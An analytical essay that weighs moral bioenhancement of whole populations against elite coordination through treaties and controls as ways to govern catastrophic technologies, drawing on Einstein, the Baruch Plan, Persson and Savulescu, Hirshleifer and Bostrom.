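# Whether Governing Catastrophic Technology Requires Population-Wide Moral Change or Only Elite Coordination

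## What is the disagreement about?

Technologies that could kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilisation differ greatly in how many people contribute to the danger. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask senior military leaders for advice, but they must transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted it. In *Unfit for the future*, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) attribute climate change to "billions of polluters", each of whom adds an amount of carbon dioxide too small to detect.

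The disagreement is over whose conduct has to change, and how, before humanity can live safely with catastrophic technology. Some philosophers hold that people in general must become more moral, with the help of drugs or genetic changes if schooling and persuasion fall short. Their opponents think the danger comes from a small number of states, firms and officials, and that treaties, laws and physical controls can shape what those few do without anyone's values changing first. Which position looks right depends a good deal on whether a person starts from an example like a nuclear launch order, where the problem is how to restrain or replace a leader, or one like greenhouse gas emissions, where the problem is how to reach nearly everybody.

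### The main terms

A catastrophic technology is one whose use, misuse or side effects could kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilisation. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the usual examples. Fossil fuels also count because of their side effects, even though their users intend no harm.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, use "ultimate harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. The term is narrower than "catastrophe", since a war that killed half of humanity and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a catastrophe but not an ultimate harm.

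Moral change, in this debate, is a lasting change in why people act. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, uses the term "moral enhancement" to mean giving ourselves morally better motives, and sets aside other readings, including one that requires only better behavior. A driver who slows down for a speed camera behaves better, but his motives haven't changed. Moral change is population-wide when it reaches most or all people. Parents, teachers, preachers and campaigners have always tried to bring it about, and moral bioenhancement would add drugs, genetic selection or engineering, and devices that act on the brain. Persson and Savulescu name altruism and a sense of justice as the central dispositions to strengthen. When Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 articles on the subject in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, no treatment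 could strengthen these dispositions in whole populations, and they concluded that many contributors overestimated what was feasible.

"Elites" here means the people who direct a technology, whatever their merit: heads of state, ministers, military commanders, regulators, and the executives of the firms that make it. Coordination among them means agreements, rules and controls that let each hold back without losing out to a rival who does not. Two governments that would both prefer to live without a weapon may still build it if neither can verify whether the other is building it. A treaty with inspections can change that choice without changing either government's values.

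### Two questions in one

Arguments on this subject tend to treat two questions as one. One question is whether everyone, a majority, or only a few people must change their behaviour.

Requiring moral change in everyone is very different from requiring it in a majority. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, notes that the pair later moved away from this position, and proposes that enhancing a large enough share of the population might be enough, much as vaccination above a certain threshold also protects unvaccinated people. Whether partial coverage is enough depends on the danger. A programme that succeeded with 99 per cent of humanity would still miss some 80 million people, which hardly matters for carbon emissions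 but could matter very much for a weapon that one person can make.

The other question is whether the motives or the circumstances of the people concerned must change. Circumstances consist of incentives, meaning the rewards and penalties for an act, and opportunities, meaning what a person is able to do. A fine or a tax changes incentives, while locking up plutonium changes opportunities. Either answer about who must change can be combined with either answer about what must change, so there are four combinations.

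| | Change their motives | Change their incentives or opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone, or most people** | Moral education or bioenhancement of the whole population | Carbon taxes, ordinary policing |
| **A few people** | Moral treatment of leaders, or psychological screening before they take office | Arms treaties, export controls on sensitive equipment |

Most of the debate compares the moral enhancement of everyone with treaties and export controls for a few. These options differ both in how many people they target and in whether they try to change people's motives. If treaties worked better, we would not know whether the advantage came from dealing with fewer people or from leaving motives alone.

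Two neglected combinations help to separate how many people a measure affects from whether it concerns their motives. A carbon tax affects hundreds of millions of drivers and householders, but it can work without any of them caring about the climate. Screening leaders for cruelty or impulsiveness would concern motives, but only those of a very small group. In 1971 the psychologist Kenneth Clark went further and proposed drugs to curb aggression in people who hold power.

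A diagnosis and its remedy can also fall into different categories. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that Donald Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that could trigger an unwise use of nuclear weapons in the war with Iran. But the remedy in their title is to limit his opportunity, by having other officials deny him the option.

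Moral change and elite coordination also depend on each other. Savulescu and Persson think effective climate measures would have to come through legislation, but that present voters would punish the politicians who passed it. They want voters with stronger moral motives so that taxes and bans become politically possible. In *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), a critic on an Oxford ethics blog observed that enhancing humanity would need a worldwide institution governed by strict principles, whose designers would share the moral deficiencies they were trying to cure. Savulescu and Persson concede that this is an uncomfortable dilemma. The need for such an institution also means that the most ambitious programme of moral change would require elite coordination on a scale that no arms treaty has reached.

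The two camps also make different kinds of claim. Persson and Savulescu say that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, but not that it is sufficient, and they accept that incompetence and negligence are dangers too. Defenders of elite coordination say that agreement among a few can be sufficient. If governments brought a catastrophic technology under control without a change in public morality, that would count against the claim of necessity, at least for similar technologies. A failed treaty is weaker evidence in the other direction, since it may have failed for reasons that better motives would not have fixed.

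### From 1946 to 2008

People had proposed both answers within a year of Hiroshima. On 24 May 1946 Albert Einstein telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to ask for $200,000 towards a national education campaign. He wrote that atomic power had "changed everything save our modes of thinking", and that people had to learn that they needed a new type of thinking to survive. The physicists Hans Bethe and Leo Szilard, who had both worked on the bomb project, were among the signers of the appeal, as the New York Times reported in *Atomic Education Urged by Einstein* (1946).

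The New York Times then asked Einstein for an article on what kind of thinking he had in mind. In the interview that followed, *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, he complained that people placed too much faith in "legalism, treaties, and mechanisms", and said that American policy ultimately rested on decisions made in "the village square". He agreed that the official American plan for controlling atomic energy was technically sound, but said it was easier to denature plutonium (treat it so that it is hard to use in a bomb) than to denature "the evil spirit of man".

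Einstein was in part a forerunner of the moral enhancers, as those lines suggest. But in the same interview he also called a world authority and an eventual world state necessary for survival, and said that "our defense is in law and order". He wanted the public to change its mind so that governments would build these institutions. Much of what he asked of ordinary people was to attend to the facts and discuss them in newspapers, schools, churches and town meetings. That is a far smaller demand than asking everyone to become more altruistic, although his closing appeal to change "our hearts" goes beyond it.

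The plan he was commenting on came from a small group of officials and advisers. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on international control, which gave the detailed work to a five-member board. David Lilienthal led the board, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist. The board's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reached the Secretary of State on 17 March 1946.

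Lilienthal's board thought that no system of inspection could reliably enforce a treaty that banned bombs but let each nation run reactors for power. The reactors produce plutonium, so inspectors would have to establish what each government intended to do with it. The board therefore proposed giving an international agency the sole legal right to carry out the dangerous steps, starting with uranium mining. If anyone else mined uranium, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it" would be illegal, and other nations could treat it as a danger signal without waiting to learn what the uranium was for. The plan relied almost entirely on controlling opportunity rather than judging intentions. It still needed the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate in setting it up, as Los Alamos National Laboratory stresses in its account of the plan.

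Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. Yet Baruch also told the delegates that they faced "a problem more of ethics than of physics", a remark that Einstein repeated with approval. Baruch, who wanted strict enforcement, and Einstein, who distrusted such mechanisms, were closer than the later debate would suggest.

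In the negotiations, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted to ban the weapons before setting up measures to verify the ban, and he refused to give up the veto. The United States would not surrender its bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Three weeks after the vote, Einstein sent another fundraising letter as chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947), whose campaign his telegram of the previous May had also been meant to fund. He wrote that control could come only from the "aroused understanding and insistence" of the world's peoples.

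One can take the failure as support for him, since mistrust between the two governments wrecked a scheme whose technical logic was good. But each government also behaved much as a cautious rival would, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. It is hard to see how pressure from the Soviet public could have changed that under Stalin.

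The argument revived in 2008, when Persson and Savulescu contended that human psychology, adapted to small groups and simple tools, was unfit for modern powers of destruction. Their paper and Douglas's appeared in the same special issue of a philosophy journal and set off what Specker and colleagues call an intense debate, mostly among bioethicists and about freedom, identity and the state of the science. Specker and colleagues catalogued about 25 arguments, only one of which concerns whether moral enhancement is needed to avert a major disaster. Under that argument they cite David Wasserman's warning against underestimating the role of defective institutions, which is close to the starting point of Lilienthal's board.

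### Why the answer matters

If most people must change morally before a technology is safe, and that change takes generations, a technology that matures in a few years will arrive before they have changed. Savulescu and Persson grant that moral education has had only modest success over the last two thousand years, and that research on bioenhancement may not deliver "in time, or at all". They take this as a reason to start at once. Anyone who thinks mass moral change is necessary but probably slow has to treat treaties and controls as ways to delay catastrophe until that change happens. If agreement among a few hundred people is enough, survival does not depend on the rest of humanity improving, though there may be other good reasons to want that.

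The case for elite coordination assumes that elites can move faster than publics. In 1946 Einstein feared the opposite. He warned against leaving "generals, Senators, and diplomats" to work on the problem of atomic weapons for generations, because several nations might have bombs in perhaps five years. He believed that anyone could understand the danger from a few facts. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, before diplomats or public pressure had produced any system of international control.

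## Why do advocates of moral enhancement say whole populations must change?

Persson and Savulescu have two separate reasons for thinking that moral change must reach whole populations. The first is that a few people would commit mass murder if they had the means. The second is that ordinary voters will not accept much sacrifice for distant strangers or for people not yet born. Discussions of their work often treat these as a single problem, but a programme that dealt with one might do little about the other.

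Both reasons start from a mismatch between moral feelings, which evolved for life in small groups, and technology, which now affects the whole planet and the far future.

### The lone destroyer

Persson and Savulescu presented the argument about mass murderers in 2008, in five claims. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes them in full before attacking them. In outline they run:

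1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science progresses, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity is wicked enough to want this, a population as large as the Earth's is bound to contain some such people, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
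4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and is unlikely to become possible soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse until effective moral enhancement arrives, and drugs that sharpen people's intellects add to the danger by speeding science up.

This argument underlies Persson and Savulescu's call for compulsory enhancement. Three years later they wrote that a few states had acquired the power to destroy the world in the middle of the twentieth century, and that "perhaps millions" of people would acquire it in this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

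Much of the argument depends on the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Harris calls this claim absurd and points out that people can save many lives in minutes, for example by raising the alarm when they notice a fire in a school. In December 2009, Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit with 290 people aboard, jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb. Persson and Savulescu answer that such opportunities are rare because they arise only when something else has already put many lives in danger, whereas almost any driver could plough into a crowd on any day. They add that eradicating smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, while deliberately spreading the disease would take less time and less medical knowledge.

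If they are right about this, safety depends on the worst few people, however decent the average person is. A thousand well-meaning biologists cannot protect the world from one who releases a pathogen unless they can contain it in time.

That still does not explain why everybody should change, since most people have no wish to kill anyone. Persson and Savulescu give the reason in an aside to the third claim. They mention two other ways to get rid of the dangerous few, drastically reducing the human population or screening everyone's genes and selecting among them, but see no morally acceptable way of doing either effectively enough. The remaining option is to treat everybody, because nobody can pick out the dangerous few in advance.

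The people who most need treatment are the least likely to volunteer, so Sparrow (2014) concludes in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that the programme would have to be something like putting drugs in the drinking water, spraying cities with oxytocin (a hormone that can make people kinder, though mainly towards their own group) or genetically modifying the entire next generation. Even then, people's bodies would respond differently, and some people might not change at all. Sparrow raises this as a worry about equality, but it weakens the case for the programme at least as much, because even a small failure rate would defeat the programme's purpose.

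It is not entirely clear how far Persson and Savulescu have moved away from compulsion. In *An Unfit Future*, Coyne (2018) writes that they had apparently dropped it by their 2012 book, but Sparrow cites a later article in which they defend it. Even in the 2012 book, they want some children to receive moral bioenhancement without their consent, just as children now receive moral education. It is hard to see how they could keep the argument about lone destroyers without any compulsion, because a voluntary programme would mostly recruit people who were never going to kill anyone.

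### The reluctant voter

In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, the last chapter of *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) are concerned about voters, and the danger they discuss is mainly environmental. They begin with past societies that lived within their resources. These societies were either so small that everyone knew everyone else, or had a wise ruler with power over the whole territory. The world today has neither advantage. Its many states compete with each other, and the poorer ones want the wealth that Western democracies have long enjoyed.

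They also do not expect technology to solve the problem by itself. Their example is the hydrogen car, which at the time cost much more than a petrol car and had almost nowhere to refuel. Few people would want one until prices fell and filling stations appeared, but neither would happen until more people wanted one. Somebody therefore has to make sacrifices early on, by paying taxes, accepting restrictions on fossil fuels and certain foods, or buying more expensive alternatives.

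In a democracy, voters have to agree to curb overconsumption, and Persson and Savulescu think human psychology stands in the way. They say people care little about strangers, and feel no more sympathy when more people suffer. People also attend mostly to the present and the near future, and feel hardly responsible for harms they merely fail to prevent or to which each of them adds only a little. Understanding how destructive overconsumption is might be enough to change a minority's behaviour, but for a democracy to avert the damage, "the majority has to be converted".

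In the same passage, Persson and Savulescu concede that the minority who respond to the facts could be trained in science and might then form a "meritocracy" intent on preventing environmental breakdown. So they accept that a small, well-informed ruling group could in principle prevent it without a moral change in everyone else. They think the whole population must change only because they want to keep democracy, and elsewhere in the book they reject a move to authoritarian government as the solution.

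Persson and Savulescu also doubt that real authoritarian governments would behave like the imagined meritocracy. The writer James Martin had suggested that China, with its powerful central government and cheap manufacturing, could quickly mass-produce clean cars for export. They thought its government would probably lack the incentive to do so during the long period before such cars became profitable, and feared that it would fall back on coal. China still burns enormous quantities of coal, as they feared, but it has also become the world's largest maker of electric cars. Industrial policy contributed much more to that change than any increase in altruism among Chinese drivers.

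Persson and Savulescu doubt that schools, religions and parents could convert the majority. They argue that moral doctrine has improved more than moral conduct. Many more people now regard race and sex as morally irrelevant, but people find it hard to absorb a doctrine thoroughly enough to act on it. Each generation has to begin its moral training again, whereas a person can quickly learn to operate a machine that embodies centuries of science. The massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s showed how fast people can regress. They conclude that moral improvement in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers is "nowhere near matching" the progress of technology.

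Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, stress that they are comparing the speeds of moral and technological progress, and that they never said there had been little moral progress. In that form the claim is hard to dispute. Its implications are less clear, because safety requires enough moral progress to handle the technology, which could be much less than the amount needed to keep pace with it.

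Persson and Savulescu argue for also using biomedical means on the grounds that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. They cite experiments by Björn Wallace and his colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Identical twins were similar in the divisions they proposed and in those they would accept, while fraternal twins were not. This is some evidence that genes influence a person's sense of fairness. But the game involves fairness between two players who are both present, whereas a voter deciding on a carbon tax has to think about people who may live a century from now.

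### How many people would have to change

Suppose a treatment worked on 60 per cent of people, spread evenly through the population. That would be enough for the argument about voters, since 60 per cent is a comfortable majority, and a smaller share would be enough in a country where many voters already support strict climate laws. The treatment would achieve much less against lone destroyers, because 40 per cent of would-be mass murderers would remain if they responded at the same rate as everybody else.

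The two dangers also involve different kinds of people. Winning an election for costly climate measures requires making ordinary people somewhat more generous. Persson and Savulescu describe bioenhancement roughly this way, as raising most people's moral motivation to the level of those who are naturally most moral. Preventing mass murder requires changing the few people who want to kill on a large scale, and a drug could raise a country's average altruism without affecting them.

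Sparrow thinks the climate programme would have to be compulsory too. If too few other people undergo enhancement, there is no point in someone doing so, and if enough others do, that person can enjoy the results without any sacrifice. Volunteers would already need the public spirit that the treatment is supposed to supply. This is a good objection where people have to cut their own emissions individually. It is weaker where they vote, because a voter who supports a carbon tax pays it only if it passes, and then everyone else pays too.

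Changing a majority of voters may still not be enough to protect the climate. The argument about voters applies only in countries that hold free elections, which excludes China, and it applies to each country separately because voters in one democracy have no say over emissions in another.

### The cautious proposal

Persson and Savulescu later called their view "cautious" rather than "confident". In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), they explain that a confident proposal would be that biomedical treatment is the most effective way to improve people morally. Their cautious proposal is only that treatment is likely to be "one indispensable means among others", alongside moral education and the reform of laws and institutions. They accept that there may never be a treatment for many of the traits that worry them.

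This modest claim is much easier to defend, but it commits them to less. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan complained that it is not very interesting because it doesn't indicate how much effort should go into biomedical research and how much into education or institutions. Persson and Savulescu reply that the claim is still worth making because many writers reject any role for biomedical means. There is some strain in their position, since they think treatment is probably indispensable but also that it is too early to judge how effective it could be. One can hold both views, but then the only support for the first is that the alternatives are weak.

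Persson and Savulescu are cautious about the means of moral improvement, but they still believe that most voters in rich democracies will have to care more about the global poor and future generations before governments can ask them for real sacrifices, whether the improvement comes from drugs, schools or both. If the biomedical research failed completely, their argument would still require this change, but there would be fewer ways to achieve it.

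### Individual minds and social structures

Advocates argue roughly as follows. To avert ultimate harm, humanity has to deal with climate change, global injustice and weapons of mass destruction. These problems result from morally defective behaviour, which comes from defects in individual minds, such as indifference to distant people and distant times. Solving the problems therefore requires correcting the defects. Traditional moral education has failed to correct them. Biomedical means may become available before long, and they do not differ from education in any morally important way, so humanity urgently needs to develop and use them.

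Critics have mainly disputed the inference from collective failure to individual psychology. Climate change results from the combined actions of billions of people, but firms, political parties, trade rules and negotiations among states stand between any one person's brain and that outcome, and things can go wrong at any of these levels. In surveys, large majorities favour climate treaties that governments then fail to agree, which suggests that voters' attitudes are not the only problem. Critics offer an analogy from physics. A chair and a window are both made of atoms, but nobody can explain why the chair breaks the window without describing how those atoms fit together.

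Persson and Savulescu replied that no social structure exists independently of people's minds, so a structure would not persist if the minds of a large majority of citizens changed. They asked critics to imagine that most people throughout history had shared the outlook of Diogenes the Cynic, the Greek philosopher said to have lived in a barrel. In that case, they argued, humanity would not now be close to exhausting the planet's resources.

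That is surely true, but it shows only that a large enough change in people's minds would have been sufficient. Different property laws or energy sources might have saved the same resources without changing human nature. The example also changes the wrong trait. Diogenes wanted very little for himself, whereas Persson and Savulescu propose to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. A world of altruists with ordinary tastes might burn a lot of fuel to give the poor a decent standard of living.

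Persson and Savulescu's own example of the hydrogen car shows a further difficulty. A driver in 2012 who cared deeply about the climate would still have had nowhere to refuel a hydrogen car. The obstacle did depend on people's minds, as they say, but largely on what carmakers, fuel companies and drivers expected of one another. A government could break the deadlock by building filling stations, without anyone's character having to improve first. Persson and Savulescu would no doubt answer that taxpayers must agree to pay for the stations. That is true, but accepting a modest tax for a visible purpose is much less demanding than a moral conversion.

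### Can institutions widen moral concern?

Powell and Buchanan agree that present-day morality is unfit for the dangers we face and that improving it is urgent, but they deny that evolution has fixed it. According to Persson and Savulescu's summary, Powell and Buchanan compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of certain water fleas, which grow it only if they detect chemical traces of a predator. Humans likewise confine their moral concern to their own group when conditions resemble those that once signalled danger from other groups. Where disease, scarcity, insecurity and ethnic conflict recede, concern tends to spread to outsiders. Institutions that reduce these threats can therefore change people's morality without treating their brains.

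Fabiano (2020) reports in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress* that their main historical examples are the movements to abolish slavery and a decline in wars between groups. They also point to the spread of human rights. If they are right, population-wide moral change is real and valuable, but much of it follows institutions built by a smaller number of people. Persson and Savulescu reverse this order, with better voters coming first and better institutions afterwards.

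In their 2017 reply, Persson and Savulescu argue that the water-flea model covers only part of human moral psychology. People care most about their children, close relatives and friends even when no outsider threatens them. Favouritism towards relatives flourishes in palaces and in the richest societies, because the highest status and the greatest power remain scarce however wealthy a society becomes. The model also cannot explain why people neglect future generations, who threaten no one. Persson and Savulescu attribute this neglect to other built-in tendencies, including a bias towards the near future and a weak response to people known only as statistics.

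Advocates of moral enhancement also ask who would create the institutions. Powell and Buchanan note that the threat of punishment influences behaviour far more than oxytocin does, and that laws can make people act with due regard for foreigners, whatever they feel. Persson and Savulescu accept this but repeat that voters must first elect politicians who propose such laws. Governments had discussed international agreements to deal with climate change and world poverty at the United Nations for decades without carrying them out.

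Two years later, in response to Buchanan and Powell's book *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Persson and Savulescu accepted the account of hostility to outsiders as far as it went, but argued that ending hostility is not the same as creating moral concern. A group that no longer fears its neighbours has good reason to trade with those who have something to offer, but it can remain indifferent to the rest. People who will live in two hundred years can offer nothing in return, so cooperation with them is impossible even in principle. This seems to me the best point in the exchange, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that trade and security alone will produce concern for the distant future.

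Persson and Savulescu also make a point that weakens their own case. They insist that a society can become civilised without its members becoming better people, and give the example of the American Wild West, which became orderly within about a century. They say human beings surely did not change fundamentally in that time. But if courts, police and settled government made the West much safer while its people stayed morally much the same, then institutions can control violence without moral improvement. They would answer that such gains are fragile, since apparently civilised societies committed genocide in the twentieth century. That is a reason to want better people as well as better institutions, but it does not show that people must improve before institutions can work.

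Fabiano defends using both routes because neither is certain to be enough. The abolition of slavery came only after long resistance and, in the United States, a civil war. He notes that moral enhancement can solve the problem alone only if everyone takes the treatment, while Buchanan and Powell's solution requires every society with access to powerful technologies to become a liberal democracy. A single rogue nation would make either approach fail. He suggests that treating such a nation to reduce its aggression would probably cost less than the Iraq War, an attempt to spread democracy that cost over a trillion dollars and killed hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison is unconvincing because a hostile government would hardly admit the doctors, and forcing it to do so might well take an invasion.

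### Governments that reshape their voters

A programme large enough for either purpose would almost certainly need the state to run it. The most familiar objection to such a programme is that it would destroy freedom. Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must, because right action is worth something only if the person could have chosen wrongly. Persson and Savulescu answer that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as naturally very moral people, whom nobody considers less free than the rest of us.

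Even if that answer succeeds, a political objection remains. A democratic government claims the right to make laws because the people chose it. If the government has first altered what the people want, their votes come to reflect its preferences and are no longer an independent source of authority. Rousseau sought a legitimate form of government while "taking men as they are". A government that wanted a carbon tax and treated the electorate until it voted for one would instead start with the law it preferred and change people to fit it.

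Persson and Savulescu compare the treatment with moral education, which states already give children without their consent. The comparison works better for small children than for adults. Older pupils can argue with a teacher and sometimes win, and adults can walk away, but someone given a drug receives no reasons to examine or reject. Children may also grow up to vote out the government that designed their lessons. It is much less certain that they would be as ready to do so after a treatment meant to shape their political motives.

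It might help if voters approved the programme before it began. Sparrow, who opposes the project, accepts that its supporters could make it conditional on a democratic decision. People who refuse to pay a carbon tax would then have to approve a treatment designed to make them willing to pay it, which seems circular. Persson and Savulescu partly answer this objection by pointing out that people often know in a calm moment that they will give in to temptation later, and take steps to prevent it. Someone who believes she should fly less, but expects to book flights anyway, might agree to a treatment that strengthened her resolve.

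This is plausible for people who already share the aim, but it gives a government no authority to treat the minority who voted against treatment. Once the programme had begun, the treatment would already have changed the electorate voting on whether to continue it.

Sparrow argues that if moral enhancement made only some citizens reliably more moral than others, they would seem to have a claim to more influence over political decisions. That would revive the case for rule by a better-motivated minority. Persson and Savulescu wanted moral enhancement to make such rule unnecessary.

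The legitimacy objection is most damaging to the argument about voters, because the purpose of treatment there is to change how people vote. It is weaker against the argument about lone destroyers, because preventing mass murder does not require changing anyone's politics. Some critics who raise the objection also accept that a safe treatment should go ahead if it really could avert ultimate harm. But the argument about lone destroyers allows almost no exceptions, so the government would have to treat even the people who objected most.

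## How does the answer depend on the kind of technology?

A moral improvement that reached most people but missed a few would help a great deal with climate change but hardly at all against lone mass murderers, because individual efforts combine differently in the two cases to make everyone safe or unsafe. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a simple account of how individual efforts combine to provide public goods, such as clean air or flood protection, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide them.

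### Sums, minimums and maximums

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good equals the total of what people contribute. Hirshleifer added two other rules. If x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ stand for the efforts of n people, and X for the protection they all receive, the rules are:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, the total effort
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the lowest single effort
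- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the highest single effort

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. In Michael Brooks's retelling (*Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*), the sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the height of that dyke determines how well everyone is protected.

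Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described mixed cases by ranking the efforts from smallest to largest and taking a weighted sum. Equal weights produce the ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest effort produces the weakest-link rule. If the weights fall gradually, the smallest effort matters most but the others still count, which is roughly the situation when countries watch for new diseases.

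Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why cooperate?* sorts global problems in the same way, and Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each kind. A single country could deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth, and would have good reason to do so even if nobody else helped. Eradicating smallpox took every country's cooperation, because the disease could have spread again from any place where it survived. The climate depends on total emissions, and in 2007 even the United States and China each produced no more than a quarter of those.

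Suppose ten countries face a common danger. Nine each make an effort of 10, and one makes none. They could raise every country's effort by 10 percent, or raise only the effort of the country making none, from 0 to 10.

| | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Everyone's effort rises by a tenth | 99 | 0 | 11 |
| Only the laggard rises, to 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

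In a summation problem, the two programmes are about equally effective. The general improvement takes 9 units of effort and adds 9 units of protection, while the other programme takes 10 and adds 10, and it doesn't matter which countries supply them. In a weakest-link problem, the general improvement has no effect, because a tenth more effort from each country leaves the laggard's contribution at zero. Even if all ten countries added a full unit each, the minimum would rise only to 1, and the same total effort could have raised it to 10 if the laggard had received all of it. In a best-shot problem, the general improvement raises protection from 10 to 11, but one country could have done that alone.

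A general rise in altruism might look like the middle row of the table if it strengthened people's altruistic motives in proportion to how strong they already were. The larger improvement Persson and Savulescu hope for would help in a weakest-link problem only if it also worked on the worst people.

Smallpox suggests that weakest-link dangers can be overcome without moral change in everybody. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease died out because people isolated the patient and vaccinated those he had met. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors gave the eradication campaign $98 million, and the countries where the disease was endemic contributed $200 million. The campaign had to reach every country, but it brought them vaccine and money, and its success did not depend on making anyone more altruistic.

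Self-interest also gives people more reason to contribute in weakest-link problems than in other kinds. An islander who neglects his dyke floods himself along with his neighbours, whereas in a best-shot problem he can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As the theory had predicted, people free-rode on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

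This is reassuring only if everybody wants the public good, and it fails if an islander wants the island to flood. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a conflict of roughly this kind, in which the defenders are as strong as their weakest member and the attackers are as strong as their strongest. Adding people to both sides of such a contest tends to favour the attackers.

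Brooks found a flaw in the island example. A nervous islander can build a dyke around all of his land, including the inland side. In Brooks's version, two people each own half of a square island. The nervous one encloses his half with a dyke three times as long as one side of the island. His neighbour can rely on the stretch across the middle, so he needs only two more lengths, along his own coast. Together they build five lengths, when four would have been enough if they had cooperated. How far a danger follows the weakest-link rule therefore depends partly on how well careful people can protect themselves. A country with good vaccines and air filters is less exposed to the worst laboratory abroad, though it pays more for its safety than it would if everyone took care.

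### Four kinds of vulnerability

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts dangerous technologies by how many people could use them to cause a disaster and what would tempt them to, which Hirshleifer's rules do not specify. He considers what would happen if technology kept developing while governments still could not reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes or make other states cooperate, and human motives remained as varied as they are now. Most people in this world are largely self-interested, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether any technology would make such an outcome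 almost certain.

Bostrom calls one kind of vulnerability "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would then probably each destroy a city, without needing to coordinate. The danger depends on how destructive the technology is as well as how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities might survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

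Bostrom sees little promise in changing people's preferences here. Where one person can cause the disaster, the number of people willing to do it has to fall to zero. Some versions would take a few hundred attackers, but he thinks that is still very few in a world of billions. He looks instead to preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to stop them in time.

His "safe first strike" scenario concerns a few powerful actors, usually states. In it, missile submarines are easy to track, and one side could destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a single blow. The side that attacked first would survive relatively unscathed, or might believe so, and the other would be ruined. Unlike the person who blows up a city with a battery, a leader who attacked first could have ordinary motives, chiefly the fear of being attacked.

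Here Bostrom thinks a change in preferences could help a lot, even if only a few states became more peace-loving. He says the scenario would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He expects such a change to be hard to achieve, but easier than reforming nearly everyone who would like to destroy the world. The change he has in mind may not be a moral one, though. Finns and Swedes do not need to be unusually altruistic to live beside each other without fear, as long as neither country expects the other to attack.

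### A small temptation for everybody

Bostrom's third scenario is a worse version of global warming, in which the planet heats by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. A great many people each do a little damage because it saves them money or trouble, and none of them could cause this much warming alone.

To estimate what more altruism would achieve, Bostrom imagines a harmful action that almost anyone could take and that would save them some share of a year's income, which he calls X. If half of humanity takes the action, civilisation is devastated. Hardly anyone would take it if X were zero, but more people would as X grew, and at some value half of humanity would. Bostrom guesses that this value is low, perhaps below 1 per cent, partly because most people give so little to global charity. He allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do an equal amount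 of good.

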